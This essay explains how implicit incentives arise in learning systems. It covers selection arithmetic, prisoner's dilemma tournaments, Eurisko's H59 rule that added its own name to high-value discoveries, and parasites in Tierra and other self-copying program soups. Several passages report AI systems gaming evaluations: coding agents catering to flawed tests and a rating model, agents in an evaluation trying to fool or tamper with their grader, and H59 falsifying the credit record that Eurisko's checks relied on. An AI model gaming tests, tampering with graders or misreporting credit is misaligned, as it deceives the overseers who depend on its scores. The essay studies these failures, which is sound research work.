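# Implicit incentives and unintended strategies in multi-agent learning systems without explicit economic rewards

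## What is an implicit incentive, and how can a system have one that nobody designed?

Many learning systems evaluate their components individually. A program for discovering mathematical concepts keeps a set of rules of thumb and gives more running time to the ones that seem fruitful. An evolutionary simulation copies the programs that do well and deletes the others. A developer may run many copies of a language-model agent (a language model that uses tools and acts over many steps) and keep the ones that finished the job. A *part* is a rule, program, network or agent that the system scores, keeps, copies or changes separately. A part's *score* is the number the system uses to choose which parts to run, keep, copy or strengthen.

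Some reward enters the system from the task or the user, as when a chess program wins a game or a customer accepts a piece of work. This *outside reward* usually arrives for the whole result at once, and the system then has to divide it. *Credit assignment* is the division of praise or blame for a joint result among the parts that produced it. This is difficult in chess because a game involves a huge number of internal decisions, and its single result carries very little information about which of them led to it. Dividing the credit equally works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently. Designers therefore use indirect rules, such as strengthening whatever was active shortly before a success or crediting the part recorded as the author of a discovery.

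An *implicit incentive* is any way a part of the system can raise its own score, whether or not the designer meant to reward it. Useful work is one such way, and in a good design it is the easiest. Other ways arise without anyone designing them, because the designer specifies how to compute the score but leaves open which behaviours will raise it. An indirect rule responds to what it measures, and designers rarely think of everything that could change the measurement. For example, if the system credits recorded authors, a part can raise its score by getting onto the record, even if it wrote nothing.

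*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a rating from a second model. If some of the tests contain mistakes, an agent that satisfies only the correct tests earns less than one that also satisfies the mistaken tests and caters to the rating model. Both incentives follow from adding two reasonable terms, even though nothing in the reward mentions mistaken tests or the rating model's preferences.

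### How selection produces behaviour that looks motivated

An incentive can arise through selection, without anyone wanting anything. Selection requires parts that behave differently, a score that depends on their behavior, and a rule by which higher-scoring parts run more, survive longer or leave more copies. Behavior that raises the score then becomes more common with each round, regardless of why a part behaved that way.

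The arithmetic is short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the standard rule for how a behaviour's share of a population changes from one generation to the next:

$$p' = p \cdot \frac{W}{\overline{W}}$$

Here *p* is the behaviour's present share of the population, *W* the average score of those who show it, and $\overline{W}$ the average score of everyone. A behaviour that scores 10 percent more than its only rival and starts in 1 percent of the population passes half in the 49th round. An observer who arrives then sees a population that seems to be trying to raise its score, even if no member has ever represented the score.

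Economists made this argument long before computer scientists did. In a 1950 passage that opens the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), Armen Alchian wrote that the economic system selects the firms that make a profit, regardless of the reasoning or motivation behind the profit. He compared this to a plant growing toward the sunny side of a building. The plant grows that way because the leaves that happen to catch more light grow faster, not because it wants light.

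*Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), which compares biological, economic and computational systems, extended the point to politics and government, drawing on economists' work on democracy. A business acts on a profit motive. It supplies what people will pay for and cheats them where its reputation will not suffer. Politicians act on a vote motive, which favours popular platforms and also favours lying when lying wins votes. A public agency acts on a growth motive. It does what elected leaders will fund and avoids reaching its goals too cheaply, because that invites a smaller budget. Nobody in the agency has to want it to grow. Agencies that behave this way get larger while the others shrink, so they soon make up most of the government. Miller and Drexler also imagine a world whose executives, politicians and bureaucrats are all selfless in their own minds. Selection there would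 still leave institutions that act on profit, votes and growth, if only because leaders must keep their positions to do good later.

Profitable businesses come to dominate business, in their phrase, "almost by definition". The argument therefore assumes almost nothing about psychology, but it also leaves open how fast the change happens and whether an agency that pads its costs ever appears. Selection can only act on behaviour that occurs. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise say that many language models probably finish training without ever cheating in ways the reward would have favoured, because they never tried those ways during training. An implicit incentive can therefore exist in a system for a long time without affecting behaviour.

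Selection can also produce an apparent motive that makes no sense for any single part. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model a population of copies of one AI agent. In each generation, every copy chooses between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and the rule in the other 20 percent, and the rewarded action is the same for every copy. Copies that chose it leave *m* copies each, and the rest leave none. A copy that always completes the task has the best individual chance of reproducing in each generation, 80 percent. But a population of only such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards the rule, which happens after five generations on average.

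If a share *f* of the copies completes the task, and the environment rewards the task with probability *p*, the population's long-run growth rate is

$$\log m + p \log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

and this expression is largest when *f* equals *p*. The population that grows fastest sends 80 percent of its copies to the task and 20 percent to the rule, although each copy then earns its reward only 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). From outside, the population appears to be hedging its bets, while no copy in it hedges anything. The result depends on the shared fate of the copies. Had each copy faced its own independent draw, always completing the task would have grown fastest.

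These results come from a stylised model, but its selection step is ordinary. Brennan and colleagues point out that a training loop may run many instances of a model and carry those whose actions earned reward into the next round, and that a customer gives the next job to the instance that finished the last one. If a test environment rewards only task completion, selection favours agents that always complete the task, whatever objectives their builders gave them, because selection acts only on what an agent does.

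Describing a system's motives is, in this sense, a way of predicting its behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris say they use the word this way, without claiming that the model contains a mechanism resembling a motive. Whether training also leaves a model with a lasting motive is a separate question. It matters because, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses, models that behave the same way in training can behave very differently afterwards.

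### What spreads when parts meet each other

In a system of many parts, each part's score often depends on what the others do. A behaviour can then score well while it is rare and poorly once it is common, so it helps to ask which behaviours would last.

The usual concept, which comes from biology, is the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once it is common in a population. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into wide use in 1973. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal definition, a strategy σ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy μ, either σ scores higher against σ than μ does, or the two score equally against σ and σ scores higher against μ than μ does against itself. The second condition deals with newcomers that score as well as the residents against the residents and might otherwise spread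 by chance.

Miller and Drexler take their example from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the prisoner's dilemma. In each move of that game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, yet both players score less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play each other repeatedly, in games averaging 200 moves. TIT FOR TAT, a simple program by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament and a second that Axelrod held after circulating the results. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move.

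To see why TIT FOR TAT did well, Miller and Drexler simulated 200-move games in a population that mixed it with "suckers", who always cooperate, and "con men", who always defect. When suckers and TIT FOR TAT players meet each other or their own kind, each player scores 600 points a game. A con man scores 1,000 against a sucker, who gets nothing. Against TIT FOR TAT, the con man scores 204, with 5 points on the first move and 1 on each of the other 199, while TIT FOR TAT scores 199. Two con men score 200 each.

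Now let a population start with 80 percent suckers, 15 percent TIT FOR TAT and 5 percent con men, and let each strategy's share change by the rule given earlier. (Miller and Drexler chose their own starting mix; the pattern is the same.)

| Generation | Suckers | Con men | TIT FOR TAT | Average score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5% | 15% | 585 |
| 5 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 508 |
| 10 | 13% | 75% | 12% | 282 |
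| 12 | 3% | 82% | 14% | 228 |
| 15 | under 1% | 73% | 27% | 232 |
| 20 | under 1% | 9% | 91% | 533 |

At the start a con man averages 841 points a game, against 580 for TIT FOR TAT and 570 for a sucker, so con men multiply and the suckers they exploit dwindle. A con man outscores TIT FOR TAT only while suckers are roughly as numerous as TIT FOR TAT players, which lasts until just after generation 10. From then on con men mostly meet one another and score 200 points a game, while the surviving TIT FOR TAT players still score 600 when they meet each other. A few suckers survive to the end, protected by neighbouring TIT FOR TAT players, who retaliate against con men.

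The last column matters most for learning systems. For a dozen generations, the fastest-growing strategy pulled the average down from 585 to below 230, and nothing in the selection rule prevented this. Without any TIT FOR TAT players, the con men would have taken over completely and the average would have settled at 200.

Miller and Drexler conclude that the stable strategy in Axelrod's game is to be "nice and retaliatory", meaning never to defect first and to answer defection with defection. They apply the term "stable" to a broad class of strategies, but none of them strictly meets the definition. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, point out that an unconditional cooperator does exactly as well against TIT FOR TAT as TIT FOR TAT does against itself, so the second condition of the definition fails. Unconditional cooperators can therefore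 spread by chance, and once they make up just under half of the population, given the payoffs above, con men can return. García and van Veelen report that every strategy in the indefinitely repeated game is vulnerable to this kind of two-step invasion, and they expect populations to cycle between cooperation and defection. A population of con men isn't permanent either, because in 200-move games TIT FOR TAT players can overrun it as soon as they exceed about one in 400.

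So the example supports a more modest claim than Miller and Drexler drew from it. The rules of a system shape which behaviours spread, and exploitation spreads as long as there is something to exploit. Con men fail because they run out of people to cheat, but a scoring rule that credits every name on an author list does not run out and cannot retaliate, so a part of the system can keep exploiting it until somebody changes the rule. Miller and Drexler's own comparison of ecosystems fits this. They list "productive and wary" as the typical stable strategy for markets, and "self-rewarding" for Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's discovery program, in which rules rated one another's "interestingness".

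### Value that a system asserts and value that somebody pays

In Eurisko, one part of the program could give another a high score simply by recording that it was valuable, whereas a seller in a market gains money that a buyer gives up. An *explicit economic reward* is a payment like the buyer's, made in a currency of limited supply that one party must give up for another to receive.

Incentives can exist without money. Miller and Drexler note that animals can take biomass and usable energy from each other and can lose them, but no transaction between animals creates any. *Economic drivers of biological complexity* (Phelps and Russell, 2015) describes fruit as a plant's payment for a service: the plant gives up energy as sugar, and the animal that eats the fruit scatters the seeds. If that reading is right, supply and demand should lead plants to provide more sugar per seed where fruit-eating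 animals are scarce. Phelps and Russell also cite a study of female baboons that groomed mothers in return for a chance to handle their infants. When there were fewer infants in the group, a female had to do more grooming to handle one, which used time she could not get back.

Raising one rule's asserted score takes nothing from any other rule at that moment. Team scores work the same way. If ten agents each receive the team's result of 50 points, the system has handed out 500 points for an outcome worth 50, and no agent gave anything up. Giving each agent five points instead removes the inflation, but an agent that did nothing still receives its share.

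"Without explicit economic rewards" describes systems of this kind, in which rewards are asserted. The score still determines which parts get limited resources such as processor time, memory, or a place in the next generation, so parts compete for a fixed stock with claims they can issue freely. Miller and Drexler compare this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each user of a shared resource takes too much because others bear nearly all of the harm. They proposed giving software parts a currency that they could pass on but not create. As they concede in their account of the profit motive, though, payment alone does not make a part honest, because a business that cheats its customers still collects real money.

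Parts of a system have found several ways to raise an asserted score without doing useful work. One is to claim credit for what others did. A rule in Eurisko reached the highest possible value by listing itself as a creator of other rules' discoveries. Another is to share in a joint reward without contributing, which makes the part a *free rider*. A part can also direct its effort at the grading system instead of the task. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were given cybersecurity tasks. They report that investigators found much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

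## How did a rule in Eurisko reach a top score by doing nothing useful?

Eurisko grew out of an earlier program called AM, for Automated Mathematician, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. Johnson (1984) interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* and reported that AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for doing research. One heuristic advised looking for examples of any new concept, and another advised studying the inverse of any interesting operation. By altering and combining its concepts, AM discovered the whole numbers, then multiplication, then the primes. It became much less productive after about 200 discoveries. The share of good concepts among its new ones fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent, and it began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

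Lenat attributed this to AM's heuristics, which he had written for sets. AM was now working on numbers and had no way to find heuristics that suited them. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes AM's successor, which he had been planning and building since 1976. The program treats heuristics as concepts like any others, so it can invent, alter and discard them.

*Comparative Ecology* points out that some rules in AM created and rated mathematical concepts, but no rule rated or rewrote those rules. In Eurisko, a rule could create, rate, rewrite or delete any other rule, including those that did the rating.

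### Units, slots and Worth

Eurisko keeps each concept in a *unit*, a record with named *slots*. Lenat prints the unit for the energy gun, a weapon in the space-war game Traveller. Some of its slots describe the weapon, and others, whose names begin with "My", describe the record itself. The Worth slot holds a number from 0 to 1000 for how useful energy guns are on a ship. It fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to make the guns harmless. The MyWorth slot holds a rating of how useful the unit has been to Eurisko, which fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and got little from it. The MyCreator slot holds "DLenat" because Lenat typed the unit in. For a unit that Eurisko made, it holds the name of the heuristic responsible.

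Heuristics are units too, with slots for when they apply and what they do. Lenat at first gave each one a single "if" slot and a single "then" slot, many with more than a page of code, and the results were terrible when heuristics altered one another. He gradually spread the code over dozens of specialised slots, and the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often produced heuristics that worked. The redesign also put the handling of credit into short pieces of code that a small change could alter.

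Eurisko's parts are heuristics, and each has a score called Worth that affects what the program spends time on. The program picks a topic, then a task from the topic's list, then the heuristics that bear on the task, favoring those with higher Worth when other things are equal. *Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981) logs a run of 20 March 1981 that shows a second way Worth affects how the program spends its time. A heuristic called H1 proposes making narrower versions of anything that is occasionally useful. It sets each proposal's priority to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the thing to be narrowed, so a higher Worth for H1 moves its proposals closer to the front of the queue. Each task in the log also has a "CreditTo" line, which lists the heuristics that will share the credit for it.

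### The rule that added its own name

One of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat writes that he examined it with some excitement but could not at first see what it did so well. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever a conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the discoverers.

H59 needed only to read the Worth of a new conjecture and write to the list of its discoverers, and Eurisko allowed every heuristic to do both. The crediting procedure then raised the Worth of heuristics whose products turned out well, as Lenat had designed it to. It did not check whether the heuristics listed as discoverers had actually made the discovery.

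Lenat's paper gives no formula for how credit changed a heuristic's Worth, so the numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose eleven rules each start with a Worth of 500. Ten of them make ten conjectures each, one rated 900 and nine rated 300. The eleventh makes no conjectures but adds its name as a discoverer of the ten rated 900. When a conjecture is rated, the program moves the Worth of every listed discoverer one tenth of the way towards that rating.

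| | Conjectures made | Ratings that count towards its Worth | Worth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest rule | 10 | one of 900, nine of 300 | 393 to 430 |
| The forger | 0 | ten of 900 | 761 |

(An honest rule's final Worth depends on when its one good conjecture comes.)

The forger's Worth rises through 540, 576 and 608 without lowering any honest rule's Worth. Its advantage comes entirely from choosing which conjectures to sign. If it signed every conjecture, its Worth would drift towards the average rating of 360, as the other rules' Worth does. If the program also set priorities as H1 does, a task the forger proposed about a concept with a Worth of 500 would get a priority of about 630, while an honest rule's proposal would get at most 465.

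Selective signing also explains why Eurisko's own checks would have missed such a rule. In Lenat's log, one heuristic looks up the recorded creators of newly made units and deletes any whose products have never found a use and whose Worth has fallen to 175 or below. In another case, described in Lenat's paper, Eurisko loosened a successful heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new version was marked as potentially relevant much more often but turned out to be truly relevant no more often. Eurisko noticed this, deleted the new version, and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one that forbade that kind of change. All of these checks rely on the record of what a heuristic has produced. H59 altered that record, always in its own favour, so it would have appeared to have one success after another in any check that used the record.

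### Why Lenat could not simply forbid it

Lenat found this kind of manipulation "particularly difficult to prevent". Heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any rule he added there to stop them from putting their names on work they did not do.

Lenat had given Eurisko units describing about half of its own functions and 200 common functions of Lisp, the language he wrote it in. The program learned that one Lisp test for equality, EQ, ran faster than another, EQUAL, and went through its own code substituting one for the other. Some of the changes were improvements, but many were errors. It also learned enough about Lisp's basic data objects to overwrite parts of them, which wrecked the environment it was running in, and Lenat found this hard to stop once it had become possible. Eurisko could also modify the code that controlled its own search, and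 he reports that such changes always led to bugs.

His answer was a *protected layer*, a small body of code the rest of the system could not modify. He describes it in one sentence, without listing its contents or saying whether later heuristics bypassed it. *Comparative Ecology* adds that he moved certain judging heuristics onto the frozen level and tuned sets of them by hand, which fixed in advance some of what he had wanted the program to improve.

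Directly after H59, Lenat describes a second strange bug. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko made a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics, on the grounds that they were terrible. The heuristic also applied to itself, and it was among the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem.

Lenat rightly calls this lucky. If the program had started with the other heuristics on the list, it could have deleted a great deal of useful work before reaching this rule. A version of the rule that exempted itself would have survived, and Lenat gives no reason why such a version could not have arisen. Both H59 and the self-condemning rule could affect the standing of other heuristics. H59 lasted long enough for Lenat to find it because it raised its own score, and the self-condemning rule disappeared because it caused its own deletion. Neither outcome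 depended on how useful the heuristic was to Eurisko.

Infinite loops were a more ordinary problem. Johnson describes mutant heuristics that did little more than trigger themselves again and again. As a partial defence, Lenat had Eurisko record how long each function usually took, so it could detect when something had run suspiciously long. But according to *Comparative Ecology*, Lenat reported that on long runs the program consistently found new ways to enter loops.

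### Miller and Drexler's diagnosis

Miller and Drexler treat both H59 and the loops as examples of the evolution of *parasites*, which use a system's resources and return nothing of value. They argue that both arose because a heuristic could assert a high "interestingness", which entitled it to processor time, without giving anything up, and this made processor time a commons.

The diagnosis fits H59 better than it fits the loops. H59 succeeded because a false claim raised its score. A heuristic that triggers itself forever wastes time, but neither Johnson nor Miller and Drexler report that looping raised a heuristic's Worth. Ordinary programs enter infinite loops without any selection, and a program that rewrites its own code at random should do so often. Calling a loop a parasite correctly describes its effect but does not show that an incentive produced it.

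Miller and Drexler then predict that if the designer banned direct self-reward, groups of heuristics would arise whose members reward each other. For example, a check might reject any heuristic that adds its own name to a discovery. If one heuristic adds a second one's name and the second adds the first one's, both pass the check and gain credit. If the designer bans mutual pairs too, a ring of three would still pass. Miller and Drexler call such groups "conspiracies", though the members need not have agreed on anything. If a variant happens to credit another heuristic and gets credit in return, the system will keep both and run them more often.

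Their most interesting prediction concerns what they call a "kickback" to a judge, which can raise a heuristic's average rating by giving more weight to the judge that favors it, without changing either judge's rating. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two judging heuristics rate a third at 900 and 300. Each does half of the rating, so the average is 600. If the third heuristic starts passing credit to the judge that rates it highly, that judge's own Worth rises and it runs more often. Once it does three quarters of the rating, the average is 750.

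Miller and Drexler inferred rings and kickbacks from Eurisko's rules, and nobody observed either in the system. They describe the later sections of their paper as mostly hypotheses to test. The inference holds only if heuristics sometimes vary in which others they credit, and if selection has time to favour the variants that benefit.

Lenat's log shows that the variation did occur. Early in the run, H1 applied itself to itself and Eurisko began making altered copies of it. Most of the copies credited themselves for the tasks they proposed. In the copy called H1-2, the credit line still named its parent, H1, so H1 got the credit when H1-2 later proposed a task. At Task 153 Eurisko made another altered copy, and its credit line named its sibling, H1-2. A kickback requires a heuristic that passes credit to another, and Eurisko had produced two of these without any pressure to do so. Both look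 like accidents of copying, and the log gives no sign that either heuristic prospered because of it.

The log also shows that processor time can easily be wasted without any cheating. By Task 137 there were six versions of H1. One differed from the original only in its short description, and another only in how readily it printed a message to the user. All six fired on H1 and proposed more work on H1, so the queue gained six nearly identical tasks, each with its own claim to credit. H1's Worth was 705 when Eurisko worked on one of these tasks and 707 eight tasks later. A heuristic that earns credit for proposing more copies of itself has a mild advantage that Lenat presumably did not intend.

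### How much weight the story can bear

The evidence for H59 is thin. It consists of one paragraph in a paper by Lenat, the program's designer, which includes neither H59's code nor a record of how its Worth rose. Two other accounts from the period differ from his in small ways. Lenat says H59 signed conjectures, while Johnson says it inserted its name into the MyCreator slots of whichever new concepts had the highest Worth. *Comparative Ecology* says it claimed to have created heuristics and gives its value as the maximum, where Lenat gives 999, just below the maximum. These differences do not affect the argument. But Johnson had interviewed Lenat, and *Comparative Ecology* drew on Lenat's reports, so all three accounts rest on his testimony.

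Lenat was also part of the system. He reviewed Eurisko's results about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after a night's run, removing heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding the ones he "understood and liked". In the 1981 log, he interrupts the run around Task 118, makes Eurisko print more detail, and opens heuristics in an editor. Miller and Drexler observe that even the protected heuristics were not really exempt from evolution, since Lenat varied them himself and gave more computers to the versions of Eurisko that looked promising.

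Eurisko's best-known success was also partly Lenat's own work. In 1981 he entered a fleet designed with Eurisko in the national Traveller tournament and won, though he had never played the game, and in 1982 he won again under changed rules. His own rough guess was that he deserved about 60 percent of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40 percent, and he added that neither could have won alone.

Because Lenat edited the heuristics by hand, it is impossible to know how common ones like H59 were. He may have deleted others without recognising them. The sample is also biased towards high scorers, since H59 came to his attention because it had nearly the highest score in the system. A heuristic that falsely took credit for one good conjecture in five, and settled at a Worth of 650, would have looked decent and might well have survived. His remark about how hard it was to prevent this general type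 of trick suggests that he found more than one example, but he doesn't say how many.

Contemporaries had related doubts about AM, Lenat's earlier program. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, partly rebuilt AM and Eurisko and examined AM's celebrated step from sets to numbers. AM had produced a class of lists that all contained the same repeated symbol. Lenat named this class "Numbers", and Haase argues that this naming supplied the link between the symbols and the idea of quantity. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, accepted that AM had shown novel and interesting behaviour but called it a methodological failure, because nobody had run follow-up studies into why it succeeded or failed. The same complaint applies more strongly to H59. Miller and Drexler note that Cyrano, Haase's own discovery program, reproduced many of AM's mathematical results, whereas no replication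 of H59 is known.

Still, the core of the story depends much less on interpretation than the claim about numbers does. Lenat could read the code to see whether a heuristic wrote its name into a slot, while whether a list of symbols amounts to the concept of number is a philosophical question. He also had little reason to invent an episode in which his program's scoring system rewarded a useless rule and he didn't notice for a while.

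Eurisko's record in Traveller, which outsiders witnessed, also makes the story more plausible. The program found gaps in the rules and, as Lenat admits, few real principles of naval design. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, which was enough. After the 1981 tournament, the organisers changed the rules to remove the features it had exploited. Lenat did not mind these loopholes, because he wanted to win the tournament. A search that found such gaps in a hundred pages of game rules could plausibly find one in its own scoring procedure, where the gap was much wider.

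### The recovered source code

For four decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this. He kept Eurisko's code to himself, and later said that he had no copy. The Alignment Forum's wiki dates his death to August 2023. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a programmer who goes by White_Flame describes reading Lenat's thesis that November and coming across the names of the files that held AM. A search for those names led to SAILDART, a public archive of the old Stanford artificial intelligence laboratory's computer system. It held Lenat's files, including code for AM and Eurisko and material on Traveller, but had kept them behind a password while he was alive. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version that runs under a modern revival of the Lisp system Lenat used, reportedly with almost no changes.

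The recovered code has so far neither confirmed nor refuted the story of H59. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports finding H59 in the files or seeing anything like it arise in a new run. Its absence would prove little, because the recovered code may not be the version that produced it. In the March 1981 log, Eurisko names the heuristics it creates after their parents, as in H1-5, so the plain name H59 suggests that either a different version created it or Lenat renamed it by hand. Lenat also did the long Traveller runs on Xerox machines, and the archive holds only what he kept on the Stanford system. Even the right version might run for weeks without producing H59 again, because Eurisko chose many of its changes at random.

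## What do parasites among self-copying programs show?

H59 succeeded in Eurisko by falsifying a record that Eurisko used to calculate a score. Parasites can also arise in systems with no such record or score. Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built such a system, Tierra, in 1990. It contains short programs that copy themselves. Ray gave them no task, so a program's success depends only on how many copies it makes before the system deletes it.

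### How Tierra works

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory, the "soup", holds about 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own simulated processor, and the processors take turns running a few instructions. Each program also occupies a block of memory. Other programs can't write to this block, but they can read it and run the code in it.

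Once the soup is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, so old ones are usually deleted before young ones. A program moves up when it runs an instruction that causes an error, so faulty programs tend to be deleted early. Programs mutate through random changes to single bits in memory and through copying errors, which occur about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

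Ray wrote only one program, the "ancestor", which is 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end, subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and reserves a block of memory that size. It then calls a routine that copies the code into the block one instruction at a time, and finally splits off the copy as a new program.

In most machine code, a jump gives a numerical address. In Tierra, a short pattern of 0s and 1s follows the jump, and the processor searches outward in both directions for the complementary pattern. Ray borrowed this method from the way protein molecules fit together, because it makes code less likely to break when it mutates. The search can continue past the edge of the program's own block of memory.

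### From 80 instructions to 45, and back

In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. Changing one bit turns the first pattern into the second. A program with this mutation finds an end marker too early, calculates its length as 45, and produces offspring with only the first 45 instructions, which don't include the copying routine.

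The 45-instruction program cannot reproduce alone. If an ancestor lies within search range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the short program's call finds the ancestor's copying routine. The short program's processor then runs that routine to copy the 45 instructions. Such parasites typically appear within the first few million instructions of a run.

The parasite uses its own processor time, so it harms its host only by competing with it. It competes well because its 45 instructions take less time to copy than the host's 80. But when hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within range. Their calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. In runs without mutation, the two populations rose and fell in repeated cycles.

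In runs with mutation, programs of 79 instructions appeared, and some resisted the parasite. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of these, it reproduced a little and soon died out. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' own accounts, explains that a program can escape exploitation if its patterns no longer match the parasite's. Parasites of 51 instructions then invaded some of the resistant populations. Ray tested fifteen variants of this length against one resistant host, and only one persisted. It was a direct descendant of the 45-instruction parasite, with seven instructions of unknown origin in place of one.

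A program that exploited parasites, a "hyper-parasite", appeared next. It had 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. The ancestor's copying routine returns control to the program that called it, but the hyper-parasite's routine jumps to the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop, so a visiting parasite's processor stays there. The loop then measures the hyper-parasite and stores its location and length in the visiting processor, which from then on copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction.

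The survivors were close relatives, and programs of 61 instructions that could reproduce only beside a similar program came to dominate. Each one jumped to a pattern at the end of its neighbour's code, and the processor continued from there into the program's own beginning. Sharing jumps this way helped them use shorter patterns and so less code. Ray called these programs social. Programs of 27 instructions, which he called cheaters, then invaded the groups by sitting between two members and capturing processors as they passed. The whole sequence took about a billion instructions.

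Ray concluded that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". A program from a longer run shows how varied these functions can be. It had only 36 instructions and saved overhead by copying three of them in each pass through its loop, a technique human programmers also use. A separate adaptation doubled its share of processor time, which left less for the other programs in the soup.

### How much depends on access

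Miller and Drexler traced Eurisko's parasites to heuristics that could claim a high value without giving anything up. Tierra's parasites need a different explanation, because programs there had no way to claim a value. These parasites could use other programs' code for free, since no program could block that use or charge for it.

Parasitism therefore does not need a reward function, but it does need somewhat more than open access, and Ray's design supplied the rest. The pattern search led programs to their neighbours' code. In the communities he studied most closely, the rule for sharing processor time also favoured short programs, so a program gained an advantage by dropping its copying routine and using another program's. When Ray made the rule neutral to length, program lengths stayed in the eighties for a long time and then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800 instructions.

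Short parasites also evolve in artificial systems other than Tierra. In *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021) started one such system with a hand-designed program that copied others. Short parasites appeared almost immediately because they took less time to copy. The copying programs also became shorter and evolved a way to slow replication, which reduced the parasites' advantage. *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* argues that parasites are practically guaranteed wherever things replicate. In a review published with the paper, the biologist Erik van Nimwegen agreed that parasite-free states are very hard to keep stable, but objected to treating the argument as almost a mathematical proof.

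How programs exploit each other depends on what they can do to each other. Avida, a later system that extended Tierra's approach, gives each program a private memory (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026, *Digital Red Queen*). Experimenters who want parasites in Avida have to add them, along with a rule for infection. According to *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities*, free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs. Avida is therefore good for studying the effects of parasites but poor for studying their origins.

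By contrast, the programs in Core War, a programming game from 1984, share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells, and any program, called a warrior, can overwrite any cell. A warrior usually wins by putting an instruction in an opponent's path that kills whatever runs it. Kumar and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and revise warriors. In each round, their system searched for a new warrior that did well against all the earlier winners. Surviving warriors split a fixed number of points at each moment, so destroying an opponent raised a warrior's score.

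Warriors evolved against a single human-written opponent beat or tied only 28 percent of 294 human-written warriors on average. Over further rounds, the evolved warriors did better against opponents they had never met, and one beat 80 percent of them. Across 96 independent runs, the warriors' behaviour became more alike while their code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and appeared only in the combined statistics, but it fits the idea that the rules of a contest select for behaviour, regardless of the code that produces it. The earlier winners never changed, so this was not an arms race like Tierra's.

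Programs can also reproduce by overwriting each other. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with about 131,000 programs of 64 random bytes each, with no ancestor and no task. Their system repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and split it again, so either program could write over the other. In 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers concluded that such programs arise mostly because programs modify themselves and each other.

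Some of the same researchers have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested directly for self-copying, whereas the earlier work had looked for signs of a takeover. The original system went through about 5 million programs on average before the first self-copier appeared, compared with about 450,000 when programs were drawn at random with about half their bytes valid instructions. Interaction between programs was necessary for self-copiers to spread, but not for them to appear. Parasitism may work similarly, with chance producing the first parasite and open access to other programs determining whether it can multiply.

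### When the experimenter wants something

Ray wanted a diverse community of programs in Tierra, and the parasites helped produce one. Because he was not training the programs to do anything, Tierra does not by itself show a failure of training. Examples of self-copying programs defeating their designer's purpose have to come from systems in which the programs are meant to do a task.

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added a task to a soup of random programs. They divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes into 32 groups and gave each group a polynomial to calculate. A program that gave the right answer for three test inputs had a 70 to 100 percent chance of being run with a partner, which it might then overwrite with a copy of itself. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance.

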